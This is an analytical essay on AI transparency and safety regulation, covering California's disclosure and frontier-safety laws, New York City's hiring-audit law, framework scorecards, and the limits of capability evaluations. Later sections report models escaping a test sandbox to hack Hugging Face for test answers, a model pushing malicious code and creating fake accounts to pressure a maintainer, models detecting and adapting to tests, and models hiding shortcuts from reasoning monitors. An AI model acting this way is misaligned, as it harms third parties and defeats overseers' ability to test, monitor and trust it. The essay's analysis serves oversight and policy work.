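| Whether they include aggregate consumer information | Some data may | May, if the sources do |
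| Any cleaning or processing, and why | "A variety of techniques", for performance and accuracy | Some detail, including tools that obscure sensitive data |
| Period of collection | About 2018 to the present | Refers to each model's own documentation |
| Date of first use | 2021 | None |
| Use of synthetic data | Yes | Yes |

The remaining item is how the datasets serve the system's purpose. OpenAI answers that the datasets help its systems understand language and the world, which any language model developer could say.

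Neither company names any datasets. Goodwin notes that the statute does not define how much detail a high-level summary needs, and that no official guidance had answered this when the filings appeared. It expects other developers to use these first filings as a guide. If they do, two of the regulated companies will have set the standard in practice, much as employers' own policies came to define compliance with civil rights law in Edelman's account.

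### Thin answers and missing answers

Most of the vagueness in these disclosures is probably lawful. The bill originally required "a description" of the datasets, but legislators weakened this to a high-level summary after industry groups objected. They also allowed general ranges for the amount of data. A court would struggle to penalise a company for answering "public data and data from partners", because the legislature deliberately left room for such answers. The public still learns almost nothing from them, so they are a clear case of letter-only compliance.

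Other answers may not comply with the law itself. For several items, developers must state *whether* the datasets include something, and "may include" does not answer that question. For copyright it is also an understatement, because text is protected automatically when someone writes it, so a dataset collected from the web certainly contains protected material. Johnston makes the same complaint about Anthropic's answer on consumer information. The company says only that the datasets may contain it if their sources do, which anyone could have written without looking at the data.

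Anthropic's filing refers readers to each model's documentation for the collection period, but Johnston found none in the document for Claude Opus 4.7, then the newest public model. He found no date of first use in either the filing or that document. OpenAI's much shorter filing gives both dates. Johnston still thinks Anthropic's disclosure may be the best in the industry. It probably is in length and detail, but it might not rank first if a reviewer checked each filing for the twelve items.

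Anthropic's phrase "billions of tokens" could be literally true and still give readers the wrong idea of the scale, since a trillion is a thousand billion. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Johnston thinks "billions" understates Anthropic's total by four to six orders of magnitude.

Johnston also points to sources that seem to be missing from the filing, which mentions web content and commercial suppliers. Lawsuits revealed that Anthropic had downloaded pirated books and hired someone to obtain and scan books on a huge scale. Anthropic could argue that a high-level summary need not go further, but an inspector who had only the filing would not have known to ask about these books. Johnston founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that has accused OpenAI of breaking California law, so his verdicts are those of a campaigner, though anyone can check the quotations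 and the missing dates.

His headline complaint matters less. An AI detector classified Anthropic's whole filing as machine-written, and the document's title still contained "DRAFT". The law doesn't specify who or what must write the summary. It would be a serious failing if nobody at the company compared the text with the datasets, but a detector can't show whether anyone did.

### The same company on a European form

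The EU AI Act requires a public summary of training content, and the European Commission has supplied a form for it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and covers one model. It reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. It names one dataset, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and identifies OpenAI's own web crawler. It also states which earlier OpenAI models generated synthetic training data.

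OpenAI clearly could have told Californians more. The difference comes partly from the form, whose fixed ranges and tick boxes leave little room for a vague answer. But the highest range for text starts at 10 trillion tokens, and Llama 3 would already have fallen into it in 2024. Most developers of frontier models will probably tick the same box, so readers will learn little from that answer about how the models differ.

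The open questions on the form worked less well. Asked for a summary of the most relevant domain names crawled, OpenAI listed kinds of site, such as academic repositories and government resources, but no domain names. Asked whether it had concluded licensing agreements with rightsholders, it ticked "other" rather than "yes" or "no", and explained that it enters into broad partnerships that may include access to content. The first answer looks incomplete under the form's own terms. Unlike California, the Commission has a named office that can ask for a better one.

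The two documents also seem inconsistent on dates. The Californian summary puts the start of OpenAI's data collection in approximately 2018, while the European one gives a collection period for crawled data that starts in about March 2013. Both may be correct, because OpenAI may have acquired pages that someone else had saved years earlier. Readers can't tell whether it did, and neither form calls for an explanation from the company.

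### Why fuller answers might not help

In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that AB 2013 would miss many of its aims even if every developer answered all twelve items carefully. They describe three fallacies, each of which overlooks a gap between publishing information and protecting people.

The *specification gap* is the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and what it requires companies to disclose. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer used her book needs to be able to submit the title and get a yes or no. Shen and colleagues call this membership access, and no current policy requires it. Even an honest statement that the data may include copyrighted works doesn't answer her question. Membership access would not be enough to check whether the data represents the population fairly, which would require a large random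 sample.

The *enforcement gap* concerns whether anyone makes companies answer truthfully. AB 2013 assigns no agency to enforce it, but the Attorney General can probably sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which carries a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the twelve items once, a company that answered none of them would owe $30,000, though courts can count violations in ways that lead to higher penalties. A candid answer could cost far more, because a developer that lists pirated books in a public filing gives future plaintiffs evidence. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims about its training data. Shen and colleagues conclude that a rational developer may prefer the small risk of breaking the disclosure law.

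Advocates of AI transparency often hold up food labels as a model. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later gave up this kind of checking. Food is also much easier to check than training data, because a laboratory can analyse it directly, while nobody can reliably reconstruct a dataset by querying the finished model.

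The *impact gap* remains even if the disclosures are informative and true, because somebody has to understand them and be able to act on them. If all the good models were trained on copyrighted text, a customer who objects has no good alternative. Firms can also respond unhelpfully. After the United States required labels to declare sesame, more products listed it, because over-reporting carried less risk than leaving it out. Saying that datasets "may include personal information" similarly protects a company whatever the datasets contain.

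The paper analyzes policy and doesn't measure how people used the filings. Its argument about specification is the strongest of the three because it follows from the text of the law and would hold even under perfect enforcement. Some developers make the opposite complaint. xAI, the developer of Grok, sued to block AB 2013, arguing that the law compels speech and exposes trade secrets to competitors without telling consumers anything they can use. That last claim is close to the critics' own view.

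### Null compliance in New York City

Outsiders know that AB 2013 requires OpenAI and Anthropic to file disclosures, but they don't know whom New York City's hiring-tool law, Local Law 144, covers.

New York City has enforced its law on automated hiring tools since July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test the tool for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is the rate at which the tool selects members of one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American employment lawyers often treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the law requires employers only to have this outcome measured and sets no minimum ratio they must meet.

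For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

These figures may not reflect mass disobedience. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, may use one but give a recruiter's opinion enough weight to fall outside the definition (or claim to), or may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this condition *null compliance*, meaning that the absence of a report cannot show that anyone failed to comply.

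The compliance rate is very uncertain because the researchers could not tell how many of the 391 employers used tools that the law covers. If 5% did, about 20 owed an audit, and the 18 reports would mean that nearly all of them complied. If 20% did, about 78 owed one, and fewer than a quarter complied.

Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. That could mean the tools are fair, or that employers with bad results stopped using the tool, gave a human more say, or decided that the law had never applied to them. The first two responses might benefit applicants, while the third changes nothing for them, but the published reports look the same in each case. Averaging those ratios to judge hiring software therefore relies on a self-selected sample.

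A regulator, unlike a student, can ask an employer what software it uses. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City had used this power. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and flagged one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Although these violations were not proven, so large a difference is hard to explain by judgment alone. It suggests that many of the city's clean results were wrong, and that some of what outsiders could only call null compliance was ordinary non-compliance.

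The department had relied mainly on complaints and received hardly any. This isn't surprising, since an applicant rejected by a program usually sees a polite email and has no reason to suspect that the employer was required to have an audit.

### Scores for commitments and frameworks

Other researchers have graded AI companies on their public disclosures, including those no law required. In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including commitments to test models before release and protect model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on publicly disclosed behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. For the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16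 companies scored zero.

A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. A sensible company would also publish less about security than about any other subject, since a detailed account of its defences could help a thief. Still, the low scores show that the public couldn't tell whether most companies had kept this promise, which is a serious fault in a commitment that nobody else enforces.

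In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frontier AI frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost no framework gave a numerical limit for the risk the company would tolerate, or specified which capabilities would make it pause development.

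A developer may reasonably object that nuclear engineers have decades of accident data and AI companies don't, so every AI company will score low on a rubric built on nuclear practice. The totals also depend on how the researchers weight the criteria. A score of 35% doesn't mean a framework is 35% safe, and a gap of three or four points between two companies probably means little. The finding about missing numbers is more reliable, because readers can check whether a framework contains any.

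Scores of this kind measure how much a company has promised and how precisely. This is useful under a process rule, but the scores are based on text, so they can't establish whether staff followed the plan. A company might ignore an excellent framework just before a launch, or have careful engineers despite a weak one. If a law required a minimum score, developers would also have a strong incentive to improve the wording of their frameworks, whether or not their practices improved.

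OpenAI scored highest on the White House commitments, yet it appears often in the disputes below. This may be partly because specific promises are easier to break than vague ones.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), its safety report on a new programming model, on 5 February 2026. SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, had been in force for five weeks. Within days, a watchdog claimed that OpenAI had broken the law.

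OpenAI's plan for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. It had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but it could not rule this out and applied the label as a precaution.

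The High label calls for several protections. Most guard against outsiders who might steal or misuse the model, but one calls for safeguards against *misalignment*, meaning a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or works against their aims while the company uses it heavily inside its own systems. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project alleged OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards.

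OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the misalignment safeguards are needed only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the report released with the model. It added that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy, citing proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

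The dispute therefore has two parts:

| | OpenAI's reading: both conditions needed | Midas Project's reading: High cyber capability is enough |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks long-range autonomy | No breach | Breach |
| The model has long-range autonomy | Breach | Breach |

If the safeguards were absent, as the Midas Project alleges, OpenAI broke its plan unless it is right about both the wording and the model.

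Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the documents' wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that if it was ambiguous, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release. This is a fair point, because a clarification published with the product looks more like a defence than a rule. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification, so OpenAI could have added the missing condition in January with little effort.

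OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project said that a less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's own system card describes GPT-5.3-Codex as able to take on "long-running tasks" and says it makes coherent progress over long horizons. These phrases don't prove the allegation, because a long programming job supervised by a user may differ from the autonomy the framework refers to. But OpenAI treated its doubts inconsistently. It assumed the worst and applied safeguards when it couldn't rule out dangerous cyber capability, whereas it relied on proxies and went without safeguards when it couldn't properly measure autonomy.

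The rough test suggested earlier was whether a firm can defend its conduct by the purpose of the rule. OpenAI does better on this test than the owner of the two-screen banner. A model that cannot work alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything, so requiring both conditions makes some sense. As far as outsiders can judge, the case is closer to honest disagreement than to evasion.

In February, California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and has since announced no finding or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex. Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. He said a company need only adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it, and change it when necessary.

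### Why process rules produce such disputes

The SB 53 dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about what OpenAI had promised, so nobody had to show that the model was dangerous or safe. Under an outcome rule, the parties would have argued about whether the model could escape the company's monitoring, and under a design rule, about whether the monitoring was installed.

OpenAI wrote the promise, interpreted it, and ran the tests that determined whether its condition applied. A regulator could challenge each step, but would have to rely on the company's documents and mostly on the company's data. Contract law partly addresses this problem, since courts often read an unclear clause against the party that drafted it. SB 53 contains no such principle. A legislature could add one, which would give developers a reason to write clearly, though they might respond by promising less.

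If a court adopted the Midas Project's reading, the regulator's victory might not last, because OpenAI could pay the penalty and rewrite the disputed sentence.

The next allegation concerned OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 for California's law and the EU's. The framework sets out risk tiers in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports that the company promised to assign each new model a tier from one to three in every category. The Midas Project found no tiers in the reports on the three major releases that followed, including GPT-6 Astra in September.

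This claim is easier to check, because a reader can search a report for a tier. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied, and that the new framework explains how its existing practices align with regulatory requirements. It had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. OpenAI might have assigned tiers internally without publishing them, and then the question would be whether it had promised to publish them. If it assigned none, it failed to follow its plan on any natural reading, which would be a breach rather than minimal disclosure.

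Some evidence suggests that a company's own framework can restrain it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. The company said its new safeguards had caused great cost and delay. A firm that cared only about appearances would have looked for a reason not to give its own model that label, but OpenAI did so a few weeks after an incident that had made the question very hard to avoid.

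### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke out of a closed test environment by using a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. They then broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion on 21 July.

The incident revived the argument from February. Nolan (2026) writes in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* that the models had reportedly worked on their own for days. That would seem to satisfy OpenAI's condition of long-range autonomy, and Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were now. The incident doesn't settle the earlier dispute, since these were newer models and one of them was more capable than anything OpenAI had released. Experts also asked whether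 the models had already reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston thought they had but saw room for argument, because the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the flaws in this attack may not have included the most severe kind.

However, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the intrusion did not meet SB 53's threshold, so OpenAI did not have to report it under that law. The law counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. It also counts harm from a catastrophic risk, but only on the scale that the law defines as catastrophic. The closest fit was a category for models that deceive their developer to get around controls, provided this shows a materially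 greater catastrophic risk. The state evidently did not think this category applied.

This is a gap in the rule, not evidence that OpenAI evaded it. Before passing the bill, the legislature narrowed some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. The definition plainly required an injury, so OpenAI did not need a clever reading to stay outside it, and it made the intrusion public anyway. The null compliance problem in New York was different because the employer decided whether the definition applied and nobody else could see the facts.

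A month later, OpenAI asked California to extend the law. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, including break-ins to computer systems. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, suggested that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but also thought the measures might be necessary. A wider reporting duty alone would not have been enough in July, because OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

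California has since turned to older laws. The Attorney General opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued on 16 November. The title page of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control. It also alleges that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

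An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that California's lawsuit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says it has published detailed reports and cooperated with the Attorney General. According to the complaint, that cooperation consisted of publicly available information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

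No court has ruled on any of this. The legal theory avoids the weakness that the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute exposed, because a claim that OpenAI misled the public doesn't depend on whether one sentence in its framework contained one condition or two. The state can compare what the company told people with what happened in its test environment. To do that, it needs the company's internal records, which the two sides are now arguing about.

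## Can tests of frontier AI models serve as outcome tests?

A legal limit on how dangerous a model may be would spare regulators many arguments over what a developer had promised in its framework. But the limit would need a test whose results are much the same whoever runs it and also hold in ordinary use. Developers and outside testers already run *capability evaluations*, which measure a model's abilities, especially dangerous ones. The scores are somewhat like emissions figures, but they depend on more choices by the tester.

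### How an evaluation produces a number

The tester chooses a danger, such as an attack on a computer network, and writes tasks to represent it. In one common cybersecurity test, the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, from a simulated network. The tester gives the model software tools and a limited amount of time or computing power, lets it try each task once or several times, and checks whether it found the flag. The score is usually the share of tasks the model solved. The developer compares the score with a threshold, above which its framework may require stronger safeguards.

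Developers want high scores on most AI tests because high scores help sell the product. A test of a dangerous ability reverses this incentive, because a low score lets the developer release the model sooner and with fewer safeguards. A developer could lower the model's score without falsifying anything, by making convenient choices about the test.

One choice is which version of the model to test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from simulated workplaces, where testers counted outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced a bad outcome in 18.8% of these tests. The rate was 8.0% with the default instructions in users' versions, which tell the model when to ask for approval. If the law capped the rate at 10%, Sol would have passed only with these instructions.

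Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that when Fable blocks a request in those fields, an older model answers instead. A test of Fable's answers to dangerous requests would therefore partly measure the older model, and a test of Mythos would overstate what most customers can get. Both tests are useful, since a thief who stole the weights would have the model without its safeguards, but a law would have to specify which test counts.

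A model can also change between testing and release. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, published observations from 23 September about an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic released the model on 9 November.

Testers also decide how hard to work at *elicitation*, the researchers' term for drawing out a model's abilities. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes the test organisation ARC Prize as reporting that Astra scored 63% on a reasoning test with the standard set-up and 99% with a different program connecting it to the test. They also choose how many attempts to allow. If a model succeeds at a task one time in ten, a tester who allows one attempt will probably miss the ability, but one who allows fifteen independent attempts has a 79% chance of seeing it at least once. The right number depends on the threat, because a regulator should worry more about an attacker who can easily retry than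 about one whom the first failure would expose.

### Refusals and the decision to stop

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal during a capability evaluation doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. If a model solves 60 of 200 tasks, tries and fails at 60, and refuses 80, it may be able to do anywhere from 60 to 140 of them.

| Treatment of the 80 refusals | Calculation | Score |
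|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 60 of 200 | 30% |
| Leave out | 60 of 120 | 50% |
| Count as successes | 140 of 200 | 70% |

With a threshold of 60%, only the last method would trigger extra safeguards. OpenAI used that method for Astra, treating the model as capable whenever it refused, and disclosed this in the system card. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) calls this a defensible choice about which error to prefer, although the card does not distinguish it from a purely technical step. The method is also cautious, because a model that only refuses today may comply after somebody finds a jailbreak. But a new model can appear more capable than the last one just because it refuses more often, which makes the scores a poor guide to trends.

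Somebody also has to decide when to stop testing. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5, released in June, on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities without more hard tasks. It relied partly on background information to judge that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access for ten business days and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit the resulting summary. Under an outcome rule, a developer might benefit from giving testers little time, because the results would look much the same whether the model lacked an ability or the testers had missed it.

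Martino Lena proposes that the EU's AI Office publish a list of the points at which such judgements arise and make developers disclose and justify the judgement they make at each. This would make scores easier to compare. An outcome rule would have to set those choices itself, because a pass mark means little if each developer decides how to count refusals.

Fixing them creates the problem that car regulators had with the old driving cycle, since a detailed test is easier to prepare for. But the regulator could publish the method and keep the tasks secret. Some of OpenAI's tests already separate testing from training. Half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreak tests came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, and the company built several tests of Astra's behaviour only after training had finished.

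### Testing many versions and publishing one

The best-known case of version selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the Arena let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the results they liked. Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

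Picking the best result from many versions of a model raises the score even if the versions are equally good, because each result contains some luck. If the typical random error is 10 points, the best of 27 identical models will score about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to the Arena and got scores 17 points apart. The Arena's operators disputed some of the study's claims and said it was not unfair for one developer to choose to submit more versions than another.

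Meta also advertised a high Arena score from an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation. The version that people could download ranked far lower when the Arena tested it. Even a carmaker's specially chosen test car has to represent a type on sale. Meta did something closer to having a laboratory test 27 prototypes and then advertising the result of one that customers couldn't buy. Meta labeled the version as experimental, and nobody's safety depended on the leaderboard. Under a safety rule, however, a developer with the same freedom could publish results from whichever version looked least dangerous.

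This problem is easier to fix for AI models than for cars. The regulator could require the developer to name the version before testing and to report every run. The regulator could also compute a digital fingerprint of the tested files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and compare it with the fingerprint of the files in use. Cars can't be matched this exactly because no two are identical. The developer would have to include the filters and standing instructions in the comparison, because the GPT-5.6 Sol results show how much they can change a score.

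### Models that suspect a test

Even a test of exactly the right version may mislead if the model behaves differently during it. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. It warns that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release.

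The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. In Anthropic's own tests, Pogorelec reports, Mythos 5.2's outputs also raised the possibility of a test more often than those of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. OpenAI has acknowledged that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

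The 96% figure measures suspicion, not a change in conduct. A model could suspect that it might be in a test and still behave exactly as it otherwise would. Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to conduct. An investigator examines the model's internal states, and a judge scores whether treating the situation as a test shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour.

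That estimate matters for an outcome rule. Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 10% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, the measured rate will be about 1.4%. If it suspects a test in only 5% of ordinary cases, the rate in use will be about 9.6%, seven times as high. If the model behaves the same either way, the two rates will be equal. The tester could look separately at the test cases where the model suspected nothing, but a set of 500 would include only about 20 of them, and they might differ from the rest in other ways.

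Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a flag from a simulated network and gave it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the task that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, though AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

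In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its belief that nothing was at stake may therefore have been partly an excuse. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in other companies' models.

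They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasoned that the situation was simulated. This is sensible because a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones can harm them. Good behaviour in a suspected test is weaker evidence. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this investigation, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of the test. A regulator with only the scores could not tell which explanation is right.

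### Liability without an intention to cheat

Investigators could establish the purpose of Volkswagen's software by examining it. A language model, however, may learn to recognise tests without anyone at the company intending it. Its training text contains many descriptions of AI tests, and a model that reasons well may detect that a scenario is artificial. An investigator may therefore find no code or email that shows intent.

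A ban modelled on the English court's definition of a defeat device, which requires a purpose of improving test results, would therefore miss most test recognition in AI models. It would still catch a developer that deliberately trained a model to behave better when it recognised an official test. Banning recognition itself would be too broad, because developers do not know how to prevent it reliably and it comes partly from abilities that customers want. Anthropic's published principles for Claude allow the model to point out that it may be in a test but encourage it to behave the same whether or not it is being tested. A rule could similarly address differences between a model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use.

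For example, the law could bar a developer from relying on a test result if the model behaves materially less safely when it does not suspect a test. The bar would apply without proof of fault, and the developer would have to test again or add safeguards, much as a firm has to replace a faulty measuring instrument no matter who broke it. A fine would require proof of fault, such as evidence that the developer knew of the difference or would have found it through reasonable checks.

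The reference to reasonable checks is important because a rule based only on knowledge would reward developers for not looking. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being evaluated more often than the company believes. Companies would publish fewer such statements if each one became evidence for a fine. A duty to measure the difference, with some protection for honest reporting, would encourage them to keep looking.

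A legal cap on how often a model voices suspicion could do real damage, even though this is the obvious measure to put in a rule. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google describes a training run in which it accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the openly discussed shortcuts would have shown a large improvement.

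Baker and colleagues recommend against putting strong training pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer trying to meet a limit on how often a model says it suspects a test would have reason to apply that pressure. They studied cheating on programming tasks, and suspicion of tests might respond differently to training. Still, regulators would be wise not to base fines on a model's stated reasoning, because doing so would deprive them of one of the few ways to find out when a test score is unreliable.

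### What would correspond to a road test

The nearest equivalents to a road test for an AI model are unannounced tests, tests of the deployed version, data from actual use and incident records.

An inspector could open ordinary accounts and send test requests at random times, so that the developer could not prepare a special version of the model for the test. This would work well for common failures, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice to a teenager. It would work less well when the model can recognize a test from the content of the request, whoever sends it. A request for help with a pathogen looks suspicious from any account, and the developer's filters may block the inspector before the test is complete.

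Greater realism can also be dangerous. A realistic test of hacking ability gives a capable model the means to attack somebody, whereas a road test of a car only adds a little exhaust to the air. In July, AISI had allowed internet access to match the tools an attacker would have. Its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened internet access and began to monitor runs as they happened, before resuming most testing around the end of September. Testers will probably have to accept somewhat artificial conditions for the most dangerous abilities, even though models can recognise such tests more easily.

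Testing the deployed version, with its filters and standing instructions, would show what customers can get. But a developer may change the filters weekly, and the results would not cover the less restricted models that staff use inside the company. A rule limited to deployed products would therefore leave out models that caused several of the incidents of 2026.

Data from real use is less artificial because the tasks come from people who wanted them done. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI used it to rerun more than 54,000 tasks that employees had given to Codex, the company's programming agent, and labelled the results for misaligned behaviour. On matched tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that its employees' tasks differ from those of outside customers.

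The labels also depended on reading the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in it. Part of the fall in flags could therefore reflect less revealing reasoning rather than better conduct. OpenAI's other tests, several of which judged actions directly, also favoured Astra, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is less certain. The monitoring problem may grow, since Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

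Rare harms are harder to measure than common ones, whatever the sample. If a tester sees no failures in *n* independent trials, the usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. A clean result on 54,000 tasks would be compatible with one failure in 18,000. At that rate, a model that handled ten million similar tasks a day could fail more than 500 times a day. To show that a catastrophic failure happens less than once in 100 million tasks, a tester would need about 300 million clean trials, and the trials would have to include the unusual situations in which the failure might occur. Common failures need far fewer trials. A few thousand can show fairly precisely whether a model leaks data in 3% or 8% of cases.

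Incident records cover far more activity than any planned test, but they are useful only if somebody searches them well. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company found this incident in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by that scan, and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

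If each of the four incidents was in one transcript, an inspector who took a random sample of a million transcripts would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them. To find them, the inspector would need access to all the records and an automated search, and would have to check whether the search missed any incidents, perhaps by planting known examples. This check is more important because Anthropic used its own model as a reviewer, though no team of people could read 9.2 million transcripts.

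In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as low, up from very low, and cited its increased uncertainty after the incidents were disclosed. Near misses like these are probably the most useful records for rare catastrophes, because a regulator can learn from them before anyone is hurt. But a company could go years without a relevant near miss, and a new model may fail in a way that no earlier model did.

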